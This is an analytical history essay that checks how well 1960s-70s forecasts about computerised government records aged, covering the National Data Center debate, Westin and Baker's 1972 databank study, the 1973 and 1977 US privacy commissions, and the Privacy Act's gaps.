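# How well 1970s predictions about computerised government aged

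## Government computers and the data-bank debate before 1975

Between the mid-1960s and the late 1970s, governments in North America and western Europe moved a large part of their records about people from paper and punched cards onto computers. Official commissions, academic researchers, engineers and social critics tried to predict the results. Some expected a central file on every citizen, some expected little more than faster clerical work, and others expected a slow loss of control over who used a record and for what. Their forecasts are now around fifty years old, and most can be checked. The debate was especially intense in the United States, where it focused on a statistical archive proposed in 1965, the National Data Center.

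### What government computers did around 1970

The computers of the 1960s filled whole rooms, and only large organisations used them, according to History News Network's *America's Privacy Policy*. Governments wanted them because clerks could no longer keep up with the paperwork. Americans were filing four times as many income-tax returns as before the Second World War, and the government was making more than 35 times as many Social Security (state pension) payments. These figures appear in *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, a 1973 Department of Health, Education, and Welfare report by an advisory committee of officials, academics and computer specialists.

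The typical government computer therefore did repetitive arithmetic on long lists: payrolls, pensions, welfare payments, tax bills. Most of these lists were stored on magnetic tape or punched cards. A tape holds records in sequence, so an operator could not jump straight to one person's entry, and offices ran their work in batches. Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of the department, wrote in his foreword that nobody could administer Medicare, the federal health insurance for the elderly, without computers.

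Police forces had something closer to a modern system. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) ran the National Crime Information Center, an index of wanted persons, stolen property and criminal histories that officers could query from remote terminals. A suburban officer's query went first to the nearest city's computer. If that search found nothing, the query passed automatically to the state's system and from there to the FBI's. The index's accuracy depended on what local forces entered, and several people sued after a department had failed to report that a stolen car had been recovered or a warrant cancelled.

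The fullest count of federal systems comes from the Senate Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights' *Federal Data Banks and Constitutional Rights* (1974), a survey that Senator Sam Ervin of North Carolina ordered in 1970. Fifty-four agencies reported 858 collections of records about people, containing at least 1.25 billion records, with over 86 per cent of the collections on computers. Both the record total and the computerised share are unreliable. Some agencies, including the Department of Commerce, reported only their computerised files, which inflates the 86 per cent. The Department of the Interior refused to describe anything beyond its payroll and personnel records. An earlier Senate survey, in 1966, had counted more than three billion records, and the government is unlikely to have discarded half its files in between, so the later total is probably too low. Ervin's staff also found that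 agencies kept many of their most sensitive files on paper, perhaps because they did not trust computers with them.

Changing what a computer did was slow and expensive. The 1973 committee described a centre that paid about $600 million a year in family allowances to 700,000 families around Paris. When the rates changed for non-working wives, young people and the handicapped, the system broke down, and its managers had to return to manual work to clear the backlog of emergency payments. Combining files that different agencies had designed separately was even harder. The committee judged that few organisations, and probably none outside government, could afford to compile dossiers from unrelated systems.

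Cost, storage, incompatible files and uncertain matching were technical barriers that kept agencies from doing things they might want to do. Safeguards are legal or organisational rules against misuse. The committee found few of them in American law, and much of what protected people in 1970 was the expense of the machinery.

### Data banks, linkage and the universal identifier

At the time, a "data bank" meant a large collection of records about people, usually on a computer. *The Beginnings of the End of Privacy* (Igo, 2015) quotes a 1971 magazine definition of a data bank as a "generalized collection of data" that was not tied to one set of questions. People were uneasy because the holder could use the data for purposes nobody had in mind when clerks collected it. One such data bank was the Department of Commerce's national census file, which had 204 million records.

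Record linkage means deciding that records in two files concern the same person, and joining them. The National Driver Register, a federal list of people whose driving licences some state had refused or withdrawn, shows its appeal and its difficulty. Before the register, Illinois could learn that Missouri had revoked an applicant's licence only by asking other states, so it tended to ask only about suspicious cases. With the register, most states found it easier to put every application on tape and search them all. Comparing whole files from different agencies like this, to find people who appear in both, is called computer matching. The computer produced about 5,000 possible matches a day. Clerks cut these to about 500 probable ones, and the operators estimated that three-quarters of those were right. That left some 125 wrongly matched people a day who might have to prove that no state had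 taken their licence away, and at least one state put the whole burden of proof on them.

A universal identifier is a single number for each person that many agencies use, which should remove most of the guesswork from linking records. The American candidate was the Social Security number, which began as an account number for pensions. After the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax authority, switched to computers in 1963, taxpayers had to write the number on their tax forms. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare committee held that the Social Security number only approximated a universal identifier. One health agency thought it identified patients poorly, because many of them seemed to have more than one number. The committee opposed creating a universal identifier then or in the foreseeable future. It would accept a step that moved the Social Security number closer to that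 role only if, after careful deliberation, the step seemed justified and its risks avoidable. It worried about institutional drift, in which many small decisions that each look convenient gradually spread a number or a system to purposes its founders had not intended.

### Three types of record

The committee adopted a classification of records from Alan Westin, an American privacy scholar. An administrative record arises from a transaction, such as a marriage, a licence application or a claim for benefit. The person usually supplies the facts, and the office uses them to make a decision about that person. An intelligence record, such as a security-clearance file, a police investigation file or a consumer credit report, holds what informants and investigators have said. A statistical record comes from a census or survey, and its keeper eventually separates the answers from the name. The committee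 observed that, by long custom, administrative records were public, intelligence records secret and statistical records anonymous.

The custom began after European governments revived the census from about 1750. People came to accept a head count but resisted questions about income and family life, so governments got answers by promising not to use a person's replies against them. If census answers reach the tax inspector, that promise is broken, and the next census will get worse answers. Moving an administrative record into an intelligence file does another kind of harm. Someone who gave an address to get a licence cannot know that an investigator will later read it as evidence, and so has no chance to explain it.

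A single system could hold all three types. The committee examined one that a federal health agency ran on an Indian reservation in the Southwest, which held some 3,500 characters of text on each of about 14,000 people. It recorded every contact between a patient and the clinics, which is administrative work. It also produced statistics on illness, picked out "high risk" groups, and kept a testing schedule so that a doctor treating a patient for any complaint could see which tests that patient had avoided. The committee thought the service was good and did not want to end it. But it asked what would happen if a patient came in with a scratched wrist and blamed a rusty nail, and the file held an old note about an emotional disorder. The doctor might bandage the wrist or might commit the patient as a possible suicide. The system was little more than three years old, and the high-risk categories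 had been added after it started.

### The National Data Center

The proposal that brought these worries together came from economists who wanted better data. In 1959 the executive committee of the American Economic Association discussed how researchers could get access to social and economic records, and passed the problem to the Social Science Research Council. *Statistical Déjà Vu* (Kraus 2013) describes what followed in detail. In April 1965 a committee of the council under Richard Ruggles, a Yale economist, reported that 20 federal agencies held over 600 major bodies of data on some 30,000 computer tapes and 100 million punched cards. The public had paid for this data, but researchers often could not find out what existed. The committee proposed one centre to preserve the data and serve users inside and outside government.

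The Bureau of the Budget, the part of the president's office that coordinated federal statistics, hired a consultant, Edgar Dunn, to work out the details. Dunn argued that storing the agencies' files was a smaller problem than making them fit together, without which nobody could measure how one thing depended on another. For example, an economist cannot tell from total numbers of trainees and total incomes whether people who went through a job-training programme earned more afterwards. Somebody has to link each trainee's record to the same person's tax record before removing the names, even though the economist has no interest in any individual. Dunn thought a start would be cheap. According to *The Federal Data Center* (Chartrand, 1968), he estimated that an initial set of 9,000 tapes, 5,300 of them from the tax authority, would cost about $260,000.

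The plan also appealed to the White House, which was launching the Great Society programmes against poverty. The budget director told President Lyndon Johnson that a data centre would help plan them. A task force under Carl Kaysen, director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, endorsed the centre in October 1966 and added that it would spare citizens and firms some form-filling.

By then Congress had turned against the idea. A Senate subcommittee questioned Dunn in June 1966. In July Cornelius Gallagher, a New Jersey Democrat, led three days of hearings by a House subcommittee on the invasion of privacy. Flow's *The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2022) counts four sets of hearings in the two houses by the end of 1967. Gallagher eventually listed five dangers: errors in the data, distortion by faulty machines, misuse by staff, misuse through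 remote access, and breaches of confidentiality. He also complained that nobody had shown the centre would be worth its cost.

Gallagher's most serious objection was that the center's purpose could drift over time. He accepted that the Budget Bureau did not want to compile dossiers, but he feared "what an innocent statistical center could turn into as the years roll by", while pressure grew to add more information on individuals. The writer Vance Packard made a similar prediction at the same hearings, guessing that an American Big Brother would be "a relentless bureaucrat obsessed with efficiency" rather than someone seeking power.

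The centre's advocates were slow to see the force of this. Kraus finds that at the July hearings they could not explain how their centre differed from a system for building dossiers. Dunn wrote to colleagues that he had not "the foggiest idea" what had started the row, and later called his thin treatment of privacy "a gigantic oversight". They had a better case by 1967. Dunn told Congress's Joint Economic Committee, the one committee that favoured the plan, that a statistical system produces totals and so offers little temptation to anyone pursuing a particular person. Ruggles added that centralising files could sometimes protect them better, if the offices holding them had abused them. Kaysen thought the dangers were unlikely enough that the gains in public policy outweighed them. These arguments all concerned the centre as its designers meant to run it, and assurances about its published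 output did not answer Gallagher's question about what their successors might do once the joined records existed.

In January 1967 the Census Bureau told an advisory committee of economists that, given the state of records and computers at the time, most government statistical records could not be matched and that matching the rest would be very costly. If the Bureau was right, the benefits that supporters of a data bank expected and the dossiers that opponents feared were both further off than the two sides supposed.

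The press mostly took Gallagher's side. The *New York Times* wrote of an "Orwellian nightmare", and *Time* magazine reported that some saw the centre as a "computerized fact vampire". A newspaper in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, predicted that the computer would eventually hold every citizen's life history, from school grades to credit rating. *Look* magazine argued in 1968 that the country already had a data centre in effect, even without a formal one, because federal agencies could match one another's data.

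The Budget Bureau gradually scaled back its plan. In February 1967 its director agreed with Gallagher that the centre would hold only statistical summaries and sample data, rather than complete files on the whole population. Officials drafted a bill, but nobody introduced it in Congress, which never voted on the plan. In August 1968 Gallagher's subcommittee recommended postponing the centre until somebody had worked out the technical requirements for protecting privacy. By 1970 the Bureau's successor, the Office of Management and Budget, had stopped working on it.

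A relative of it soon appeared. In 1972 the General Services Administration, which supplies federal agencies with buildings and equipment, was preparing FEDNET, a system to centralise computing and telecommunications for any number of agencies. It kept quiet about this when Ervin's staff asked for its present and proposed systems. The staff of the Senate Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights called FEDNET a reincarnation of the National Data Center and thought it might well meet the same end. (Igo dates the scheme to 1970 and credits it to the government's accounting office; the subcommittee had dealt with the agency directly, so its version is probably the right one.)

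Bassney and Clemens (2023), in *When the State Chooses Not to See*, call the data centre a "non-event" and find it surprising that the American state still lacks a centralised national system of data collection. The non-event makes the critics' forecast hard to judge. They warned that the centre would become a store of dossiers, and partly because of that warning, it never opened. A forecast that fails because people acted on it is self-defeating. The absence of the dossiers therefore does not show whether the critics were right, since nobody saw what the centre would have become.

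Public unease continued after the plan ended. In a 1971 survey that Igo cites, 58 per cent of respondents expected people to use computers for surveillance. In 1974 Congress passed the Privacy Act, which regulates the records that federal agencies keep on individuals.

### Who made the forecasts

The forecasters used four main approaches. Researchers visited organisations to see what computers had changed; Westin and Michael Baker made 55 such visits for a National Academy of Sciences study that appeared in 1972. Commissions took evidence from witnesses, and the 1973 committee heard more than 100. Both that committee and a commission that reported in 1977 promoted fair information practices, which are rules that let people see and correct their records and that limit new uses of those records. Engineers and expert panels based their forecasts on the cost and capacity of machines. Critics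 such as the law professor Arthur Miller based theirs on what they knew of bureaucracies and power. The groups overlapped. Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation, a research institute long involved in computing, chaired the 1973 committee, and Miller sat on it.

For each group, the main questions are what it expected and by when. The groups gave dates much less often than expectations. The Winston-Salem newspaper wrote only of what would "ultimately" happen, so its prediction can never be proved wrong. Westin was more exact in testimony reproduced in the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Senate Report No. 93-1183* (1974). He warned that if Congress put off acting in 1974–75, agencies would build or expand many major data systems in ways that would make them extremely costly to alter later. That forecast can be checked because it includes a period, a condition and an observable result.

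## The 1972 National Academy study and its forecasts

By the time Westin gave that warning, he had spent three years studying how organisations used computers. From 1969 to 1972 he directed the National Academy of Sciences' Project on Computer Databanks, with $164,000 from the Russell Sage Foundation. He and the sociologist Michael Baker wrote its report, *Databanks in a Free Society* (1972), which Westin called the first nationwide factual study of what computers were doing to American record-keeping. Its main finding was that computers had so far changed much less than either their critics or their owners claimed.

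Westin was an unlikely person to reassure the public. His book *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) had called for new privacy protections, he chaired the American Civil Liberties Union's privacy committee, and in 1968 he had written his own magazine scenario of computerised life. The project's 18 advisers included Dunn and Ruggles, who had planned the National Data Center, and Gallagher, who had led the opposition to it. The board also included the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, Arthur Miller, and the general counsel of the computer manufacturer IBM.

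### How Westin and Baker chose their sites

Westin described the method in a summary for a trade magazine, Computers and Automation (1973). Project staff visited 55 organisations, chosen because they were among the most advanced users of computers in sensitive fields of record-keeping. The report profiles 14 of them. Six were public bodies, including the Social Security Administration, the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the Kansas City police. The other eight included Bank of America, a credit bureau, a health plan and the Mormon church. For each one, the staff recorded how it had kept records before computers, what computers had changed, what disputes over civil liberties it had already faced, and what it planned to computerise in the next five years.

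Choosing the most advanced sites was a sensible way to test the critics' claim. If computers inevitably lead organisations to build dossiers, the organisations with the best computers should have been building them by 1970. But a sample of 55 leading organisations cannot show how common any practice was nationally.

Westin and Baker tried to fill the gap with a national postal survey, which drew replies from more than 1,500 government agencies and private organisations. Westin's summary does not say how many questionnaires they sent, so readers cannot work out the response rate, which matters because organisations with something to hide had good reason not to reply. Voluntary requests could draw few answers. When Canada's Privacy and Computers Task Force (1974) studied personal records between May and September 1971, it asked 187 industrial and professional associations for written submissions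 and received them from 14 organisations. On the visits, the staff depended on managers to let them in and answer truthfully. Even Senator Ervin, with the authority of Congress, got incomplete answers from federal agencies in the same years.

The staff had other evidence to check their findings against. They collected documents on computerised records from more than 500 organisations, studied the law in 25 fields of record-keeping, and interviewed computer companies, trade unions and civil liberties groups. They also gathered material on 23 other countries.

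### What they found

According to Westin, critics believed that computers would inevitably lead organisations to collect more intrusive details about people, merge separate confidential files, and share data with new recipients. He and Baker found that computers were not yet having these effects in the overwhelming majority of the 55 organisations. Some agencies and firms had announced plans in the 1960s to combine everything they held on each person, but none of these plans for "total" consolidation had yet succeeded. Three decades later, in *Social and Political Dimensions of Privacy*, Westin (2003) gave the main reasons: processing and storage were expensive, software was limited, and organisations guarded their databases as competitive assets.

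Organisations had also carried their old rules into the new systems. Buying a computer neither improved nor worsened people's ability to see and challenge their records. Where legislators had recently passed new protections, computerised offices followed them as fully as offices that still used paper. Westin and Baker found some organisations that processed people in bulk and raised serious questions of fairness, but those organisations had treated people the same way before they had computers.

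Even the most computerised organisations kept their most sensitive information on paper, as Ervin's staff also found in federal agencies. This protected people only as long as it lasted. The Office of Technology Assessment (1986), in *Electronic Record Systems and the Privacy Act*, asked federal agencies about their ten largest systems of personal records. Forty per cent of the systems they reported were still manual, but the figure was only 22 per cent for systems that covered more than 500,000 people. (The tax authority, the Army and the Navy did not reply, so the real picture may differ.)

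By 1972, computers had helped organisations keep more complete and up-to-date records, answer queries faster and make more use of what was already in their files. Data-exchange networks had grown dramatically, although mostly among organisations that had shared data before computerising. Organisations also ran some large databases that they could not have run on paper. Westin said that police forces, credit bureaux and charge-card companies had already felt these changes.

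Other official bodies took the study seriously. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's committee listed *Databanks in a Free Society*, in the transmittal letter to its 1973 report, among the works whose "concerns and perspectives" it shared. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, later summarised the study as concluding that computerisation was not the villain people had often made it out to be.

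### The quarrel with the critics

Westin and Baker thought the public had profoundly misunderstood what computers were doing. They partly blamed managers, whose inflated claims for their own systems had frightened people needlessly. They also blamed commentators who had done too little research and given the press "entirely incorrect pictures" of police, airline-reservation and charge-card systems.

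Westin's summary does not name these commentators, but an essay by Miller from around 1971, included in the Domestic Council Committee on the Right of Privacy's *Privacy, a Public Concern*, makes the kind of claim that was in dispute. Miller wrote that anyone who took a flight, booked a room with a hotel chain or rented a car was likely to "leave distinctive tracks in the memory of a computer", which could reveal a great deal about the person's habits and associates if combined. He was describing what computers made possible, but a reader could easily have concluded that somebody was already combining these records. Westin and Baker had gone to check whether anyone was, so their evidence on this point was better than his.

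Their view of the future was much closer to Miller's. They predicted that one or two large systems would dominate fields such as bank accounts, charge cards and travel reservations. A person's record in such a system would become more comprehensive, and "a very inviting target for investigators of all kinds". They wanted legislators to set rules for police access before that happened. They therefore shared Miller's worry about travel records, but expected the problem to arise later.

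### The forecasts

Westin's 1973 summary contains five forecasts that are specific enough to set out separately.

| What Westin and Baker expected | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| No foreseeable development will alter the technological, organisational and political considerations behind the debate. Computers will improve, but without a radical departure from what they can already do. | Rest of the 1970s | None |
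| Organisations that have computers will find it easier and cheaper to share data. | Rest of the 1970s | None |
| One or two large systems will dominate in each of several fields, including charge cards and travel reservations. | No date | None |
| Organisations will computerise more sensitive records, build larger instant-access networks and consolidate scattered records, especially in criminal justice, finance and welfare. | 1973–78 | None |
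| Organisations' use of records could end up "too far outside the rule of law". | Systems under construction in 1973–78 | If lawmakers and managers fail to create safeguards and public review |

The forecast of cheaper sharing is the easiest to check, because costs can be counted. The forecast about the terms of the debate is much harder to check, because people can disagree about whether a new practice has changed the "considerations" behind an argument or only made them more pressing. The last forecast is a conditional warning, much like the one Westin gave Congress in 1974, so it would be unfair to count it as wrong if legislators had acted on it.

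Westin and Baker were right that the critical period would matter for the law. Congress acted, at least in part, by passing the Privacy Act in 1974 and the Right to Financial Privacy Act in 1978. The 1978 act gave bank customers some protection against federal requests for their records.

In 2003, Westin recalled a bolder forecast, in which lower costs and better software would let organisations automate personal information much more extensively in the later 1970s and beyond, and potentially "transform" how they made decisions. This is hard to reconcile with the 1973 statement in Computers and Automation that no such change was foreseeable in the 1970s, unless he meant that most of the change would come after that decade. The 1973 statement is the better guide to what he expected, because he wrote it before he knew what would happen.

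### Cheaper sharing

Westin and Baker correctly identified cheaper and easier sharing of files as the most important coming development for civil liberties, and said that it made clear legal limits on sharing "imperative". Yet they did not think it would change the basic terms of the problem. These two judgements are consistent only if something other than cost was keeping organisations from sharing files. If laws and customs were holding organisations back, they would continue to do so when sharing became cheap, but if the main obstacle was expense, organisations would start to share more.

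Visits in 1970 could not show which of these was true. A welfare office might never compare its files with the tax authority's because its rules forbade it, or because it could not afford the months of programming. A visitor would see the same thing in both cases, and the manager might not know which reason mattered more, because nobody had ever had to decide. Asking about plans for the next five years would help only a little, since managers rarely plan for things they assume they cannot afford.

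The study did contain some evidence on this question. Where computers had made exchange easy, as for police forces and credit bureaux, the networks had grown dramatically. These organisations were already sharing, so they had not needed to overturn an old rule. The National Driver Register shows the same pattern. States had always been free to ask about every applicant, but most did so only once a central computer made it easy.

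The finding that organisations kept their old rules is less reassuring than it sounds. A rule that lets an agency share records has little effect while sharing is expensive, so nobody has much reason to tighten it. When sharing becomes cheaper, the agency can share far more records under the same rule.

Miller's essay at least took this possibility into account. He argued that organisations tended to ask for more information as they became able to handle more, and cited the questions on the 1970 income-tax form, compared with those on the 1960 form. The example is weak, because a tax form can get longer for reasons unrelated to computers. But a comparison over time, which a single round of visits could not provide, was the right sort of evidence for a forecast.

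The Office of Technology Assessment's *Electronic Record Systems and Individual Privacy* (1986) reported that federal agencies were exchanging whole systems of records "in a way not envisioned in 1974" and that computer matching was becoming routine in many benefit programmes. It noted that agencies could in theory have matched files in 1974, but that the number of records had made it impractical. This suggests that much of the restraint Westin and Baker credited to rules and traditions came from the difficulty of processing so many records. Their forecast ran only to the end of the 1970s, so the later changes do not strictly refute it.

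The 1972 study's first remedy was a legal right for people to see and challenge almost every government file about them. That right works well when an official looks up one person's record to make a decision. It works badly when a computer compares millions of records at once, because most of the people in the files never learn about the comparison and have no reason to ask. The Office of Technology Assessment made this criticism of the Privacy Act, whose rights were based on the assumption that agencies would use records one at a time. That was a fair description of what most agencies did in 1972.

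### Their defence of policy over machines

Westin and Baker wrote that "man is still in charge of the machines". People choose what an organisation collects, who receives it and whether anyone can contest it, and they cannot blame the computer for those choices. Westin and Baker also rejected the idea that there had been a golden age of privacy before computers. They thought the real problem was that computers had made large organisations more powerful just when many Americans had stopped trusting them and were disputing the standards by which those organisations judged people.

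They therefore asked for choices to be made deliberately. They wanted people to have the right to see their own files, and every level of government to publish a "Citizen's Guide to Files" listing the records it held. They also wanted clear rules on when organisations could share sensitive data, and limits on what they could collect or pass on. An employer, for example, might no longer learn of an arrest that had not led to a conviction. They urged the computer industry to develop better technical protection, though they doubted that any "technological fix" could solve the problem. They suggested moving national criminal histories from the FBI to an independent agency with public representatives on its board. They also asked Congress to reconsider the spread of the Social Security number, which made record linkage easier and cheaper, although linkage was possible without it.

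Their argument is correct but incomplete. People decided whether agencies compared their files, but cheaper computers can change which decisions people face. The cost of a comparison affects whether anyone proposes it, and an official who can run one cheaply faces a different choice from one who must first find the money for a new system.

Westin and Baker also thought exaggeration was dangerous in itself. If people believed that organisations had already built the surveillance systems they feared, they risked "surrendering without a fight" the border between limited uses of computers and surveillance. The evidence of the previous few years was mostly against this forecast. Newspapers had exaggerated what the National Data Center's planners intended, and the alarm helped to stop the plan instead of persuading people that they had already lost.

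## American commissions of 1973 and 1977

Two official bodies in the 1970s examined how record-keeping affected the people in the files. They relied mainly on testimony, whereas Westin and Baker had visited organisations to see what they were doing with computers. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare committee reported in July 1973 and supplied the principles behind the Privacy Act of 1974. That act set up the Privacy Protection Study Commission, which spent two years examining how the principles worked in practice and reported in July 1977. Willis Ware chaired the committee and was vice-chairman of the commission.

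### What the 1973 committee heard

The committee heard witnesses from more than 50 organisations, wrote to about 250 trade associations, professional bodies and public interest groups, and read the reports of similar inquiries in Canada, Britain and Sweden. Several members had run large personal-data systems themselves, including the director of New York State's criminal-justice information system. When the committee first met, in spring 1972, most members probably saw no urgent problem, and some expected better access controls to prevent one, but the hearings gradually changed their minds.

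That change is some evidence for the conclusion, since people who operate such systems have reasons to resist it. But testimony is better evidence that a harm can happen than of how often it does. The committee had no sample of sites comparable to Westin and Baker's 55, and it mostly reported cases without saying how common they were.

It concluded that computers had three effects on record-keeping. Organisations could process much more data, and they could reach it more easily, even across organisational boundaries. A new class of technical staff had also come to run the records, often with little contact with the people who supplied or used the data.

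Processing grew for an economic reason. Much of the cost of a new system came at the start, in equipment, design, programming and the conversion of paper files, so managers had good reason to spread that cost over as many records as possible and to save money elsewhere. They often saved money by making people choose their own categories on a form. Clerks could note an unusual case in the margin of a paper file, but they could add a comment to a computer record only if its designers had left room for one.

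Easier access meant that more people saw each record. Once a police force had reported an arrest to the FBI's index, any qualified user could retrieve it. In some states, qualified users included employers and the boards that licensed barbers and plumbers. If the force later reported that the case had collapsed, nobody could be sure that everyone who had seen the arrest would see the correction.

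The committee worried about technical staff because the staff gained from any increase in the use of data, even if the new use had little value. Technical staff also tended to treat questions of social policy as questions of efficiency. For example, they saw a universal identifier as a convenient way to update files.

The committee's main conclusion was that computerised records affected people much more easily than people could affect the records. A factory that makes shoddy goods soon hears from its customers, but someone with a bad record at a government office usually has no other office to go to and may not know that the record exists. However, competition seemed to restrain some businesses, such as banks, that needed regular contact with customers to keep their records straight. Students had also folded and mutilated punched cards, forcing a number of colleges to abandon automated registration.

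The committee's argument did not assume that people had once had more privacy. In a small town everyone knew everyone's business, but a person could usually find out who was spreading a false story and call them to account. The argument also did not depend on better machines, since the committee expected no dramatic technical advance in the next few years. It is compatible with what Westin and Baker found, because an organisation can keep all its old rules after buying a computer and those rules can still become harder to contest for the people subject to them.

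### The driver register and the dragnet

The committee's most carefully worked-out example was the National Driver Register. Most states checked every licence applicant against it, not just suspicious ones. The committee called this a "dragnet", its term for any systematic screening of a whole population to find the few members with a particular characteristic.

The operators estimated that of the 500 matches a day that survived the clerks' checks, 375 were right and 125 wrong. If the clerks rejected no true matches, only 7.5 per cent of the computer's original 5,000 were correct. Over 250 working days, the remaining errors would have affected about 31,000 people. Both figures depend on the operators' estimate of their own accuracy.

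Searching everyone, rather than only suspicious applicants, makes each match less trustworthy even if the matching method stays the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that the method finds every hidden revocation and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. If a state checks 1,000 suspicious applicants, of whom 200 are hiding something, it gets 200 true matches and 8 false ones, so about 4 per cent of its matches are wrong. If it checks 10,000 ordinary applicants, of whom 100 are hiding something, it gets 100 true matches and 99 false ones, so about half are wrong. An official who had learned to trust matches when only suspicious applicants were checked would be badly misled once everyone was.

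The register's reply was only supposed to prompt the state to look further. If the state did so, a wrongly matched applicant might lose a few days. At least one state left the proof to the applicant, which was much harsher. An official had the standing to ask the one state that had supposedly withdrawn the licence, and could settle the question that way. The applicant had to prove that their licence had not been withdrawn, and might not know how the mistake arose.

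The committee did not think this made the register a bad idea. It accepted that keeping dangerous drivers off the road could save lives, and 375 correct matches a day is a substantial benefit. A state could have kept nearly all of that benefit by doing the checking itself. The injustice came from a choice about who should bear the consequences of the computer's errors, and easier searching meant that choice affected many more people.

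### Break-ins and misuse by staff

The committee thought a properly defended computer would be safer than a paper file against all but the best-equipped intruders, though it admitted that many systems were not properly defended. Much of the public's fear concerned outsiders breaking into a central data bank, but the committee believed that most leaks came from employees who took bribes or did favours for friends. The harder problem was stopping people with authorised access from using it for unauthorised purposes.

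The Privacy Protection Study Commission's *Personal Privacy in an Information Society* (1977) describes a larger abuse by insiders. Between April 1971 and February 1974, the FBI flagged names in its national crime index for the Department of Justice and other federal agencies. Whenever a state or local agency asked about a flagged person, the system recorded the query for federal agents to examine. About 4,700 of the people flagged had no criminal record. No access control could have prevented this, because the FBI ran the index.

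The commission also found a case that cast doubt on technical defences. In 1976 the Social Security Administration assured it that private insurers handling Medicare claims could not reach the agency's other files. Three months later the agency announced that it had been wrong. Its staff had found that someone could fairly easily alter the terminals at two insurers to reach those files, though the agency believed nobody had.

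Later breaches exposed a weakness in the committee's view. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal civil service, announced that hackers had taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people over a network, using a contractor's stolen login. A 2006 breach at the Department of Veterans Affairs was closer to what the committee expected. An employee had taken home data on 26.5 million people, and burglars stole the equipment it was stored on.

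Two large breaches cannot refute a claim about what causes most leaks, but they show that the most common cause may not be the most damaging. A bribed clerk in 1973 could pass on a few files at a time, while an intruder on a network can copy all of them. The committee assumed that an intruder would need detailed technical knowledge and possibly secret access to the building. Networks removed the need to enter the building, and the committee's forecast poorly predicted the source of some of the largest losses.

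### The five fair information practices

The committee's remedy was a federal Code of Fair Information Practice, which would apply to government and private organisations alike. It rested on five principles:

1. No organisation may keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
2. People must be able to find out what a record says about them and how the organisation uses it.
3. People must be able to stop an organisation from using information for a new purpose without their consent.
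4. People must be able to correct or amend a record about themselves.
5. An organisation must make sure its data are reliable enough for their intended use, and take precautions against misuse.

Earlier writers, including Westin, had defined privacy as a person's right to decide what others may know about them. The committee thought this gave the individual too much control. A bank and its customer both need the account record, so neither should control it alone. The committee's definition instead gave people a right to take part in decisions about what went into a record and who could see it.

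*Records, Computers, and the Rights of Citizens* (1973) considered a federal agency that would license every personal-data system, but rejected the idea as too complicated and costly. It expected the courts to enforce its code of fair information practice instead, through individual or group lawsuits for actual and punitive damages. Organisations would have to log every use of their data and specify penalties for any employee who retaliated against a whistleblower.

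The third principle bears most directly on institutional drift, since it requires consent each time a record is used for a new purpose. But the committee allowed exceptions that the law specifically authorised. The principle therefore stops an agency from expanding a system on its own initiative, but not when Congress approves the expansion. For example, two days after passing the Privacy Act, Congress passed a law creating a Federal Parent Locator Service, which could obtain information from the Social Security Administration regardless of the restrictions in other statutes.

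### The Privacy Act and the gap in it

The Privacy Act applied much of the code to federal agencies and left private organisations out. An agency had to publish a yearly notice of each system of records it kept on people. It could collect only information that was relevant and necessary to its lawful purposes. It had to get that information from the person concerned where practicable, and explain why it was asking. People gained rights to see their records, ask for corrections and sue. *Personal Privacy Protection* (Relyea, 2001) notes that Congress allowed general exemptions for the Central Intelligence Agency and for federal criminal law enforcement agencies.

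The act also restricted disclosure, with ten categories of exception. The most important covered "routine use", meaning any disclosure compatible with the purpose for which the agency had collected the information. Agencies read "compatible" very differently. The Marshals Service allowed itself to send records to any federal agency deciding on a licence, grant or other benefit. The Social Security Administration stopped sending the Railroad Retirement Board the data it used to check unemployment payments. The board estimated this cost it more than $85,000 a year in unnecessary payments.

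The Privacy Protection Study Commission based its assessment of the act on 60 days of hearings and meetings, at which more than 300 witnesses testified, and on hundreds of interviews with agency staff. It called the act a large step forward and agencies' compliance "neither deplorable nor exemplary". The law had cost far less to run than officials had predicted. Few people had used it to see their records, and most who had were current or former federal employees.

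The commission traced many of the act's failures to two definitions. The act defined a "record" as any information about a person that contained a name, number or other identifier. But most of its protections applied only to a "system of records", meaning a group of records from which an agency actually retrieved information by name or identifier. A file full of names fell outside these protections if the agency looked things up in some other way.

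The Privacy Protection Study Commission's appendix volume, *The Privacy Act of 1974*, gives examples. The Department of the Interior filed job candidates recommended by members of Congress under the politicians' names. The Maritime Administration filed information on the directors of shipbuilding firms by shipyard and contract. Neither agency was breaking the law. One small unit in another agency rearranged its personnel records by civil-service grade to escape the act. Other agencies did more than they had to. The Navy, for example, applied the act to interview records that it filed by date.

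These paper files were minor compared with what computers could do. Congress had written the definition with filing cabinets in mind, where a clerk needs a name to find a folder, but a computer can search by characteristics. The commission's playful example was a search for every blonde, female executive director of a federal commission. A more troubling example was the Veterans Administration, which had searched by psychiatric diagnosis, age and other attributes to produce lists of names for another agency.

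The act may have covered the veterans' files anyway, if staff also looked up patients by name. The gap mattered most for a system that an agency searched only by attribute or by scanning text. People had no right to see their records in such a system, and the agency had no duty to announce that the system existed. The gap would therefore widen as agencies replaced filing cabinets with searchable computers, even if no official tried to evade the law.

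The Privacy Protection Study Commission wanted Congress to drop the retrieval test and give people a right to any record an agency could find without unreasonable effort, including records they could help it locate. The commission drafted a complete replacement for the act, but Congress kept the test.

### The forecast about small systems

The commission thought the main danger was a gradual loss of liberty, not a deliberate plan to abuse records. It feared this would happen as agencies automated and connected many small systems, "each of which alone may seem innocuous, even benevolent, and wholly justifiable". These systems would be harder to oppose than the National Data Center, a single proposal that critics had fought in the 1960s, because there would be hundreds of them and most would be sensible.

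The commission expected this because agencies had to report new or altered systems to Congress, the Office of Management and Budget and the commission itself, but none of these bodies had enough expert staff to evaluate every report. Nobody was responsible for deciding whether a system should exist. By the end of 1975 agencies had declared 6,723 systems containing 3.8 billion records on individuals. By 1979 the total was over 4 billion, or about 18 for each citizen, according to Time's *A Plan to Protect Privacy*.

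This forecast has no date and no measure of how much liberty people would lose. The part about connections is much easier to check, and it came true at least to the extent that Congress amended the Privacy Act in 1988 to regulate computer matching between agencies.

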